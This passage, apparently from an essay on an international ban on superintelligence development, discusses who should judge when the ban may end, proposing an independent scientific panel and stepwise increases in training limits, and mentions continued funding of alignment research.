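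It would also need to decide who judges the results. If the Executive Council does, the ban can end only when both great powers agree, and the one that expects to lose the next race has a reason to keep finding the evidence inadequate. The union's inspectors would also have a conflict of interest, because they could lose their jobs if the ban ended. An independent scientific panel could apply tests written before the ban began and publish its findings, which the council could reject only by a vote. The panel could approve small steps, such as a tenfold increase in the training limit, and observe the effects of each before recommending another.

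The ban may end before anyone meets these conditions. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The union could prepare for this by requiring members to keep funding alignment research and sharing the results throughout the ban, even while the danger seemed remote.
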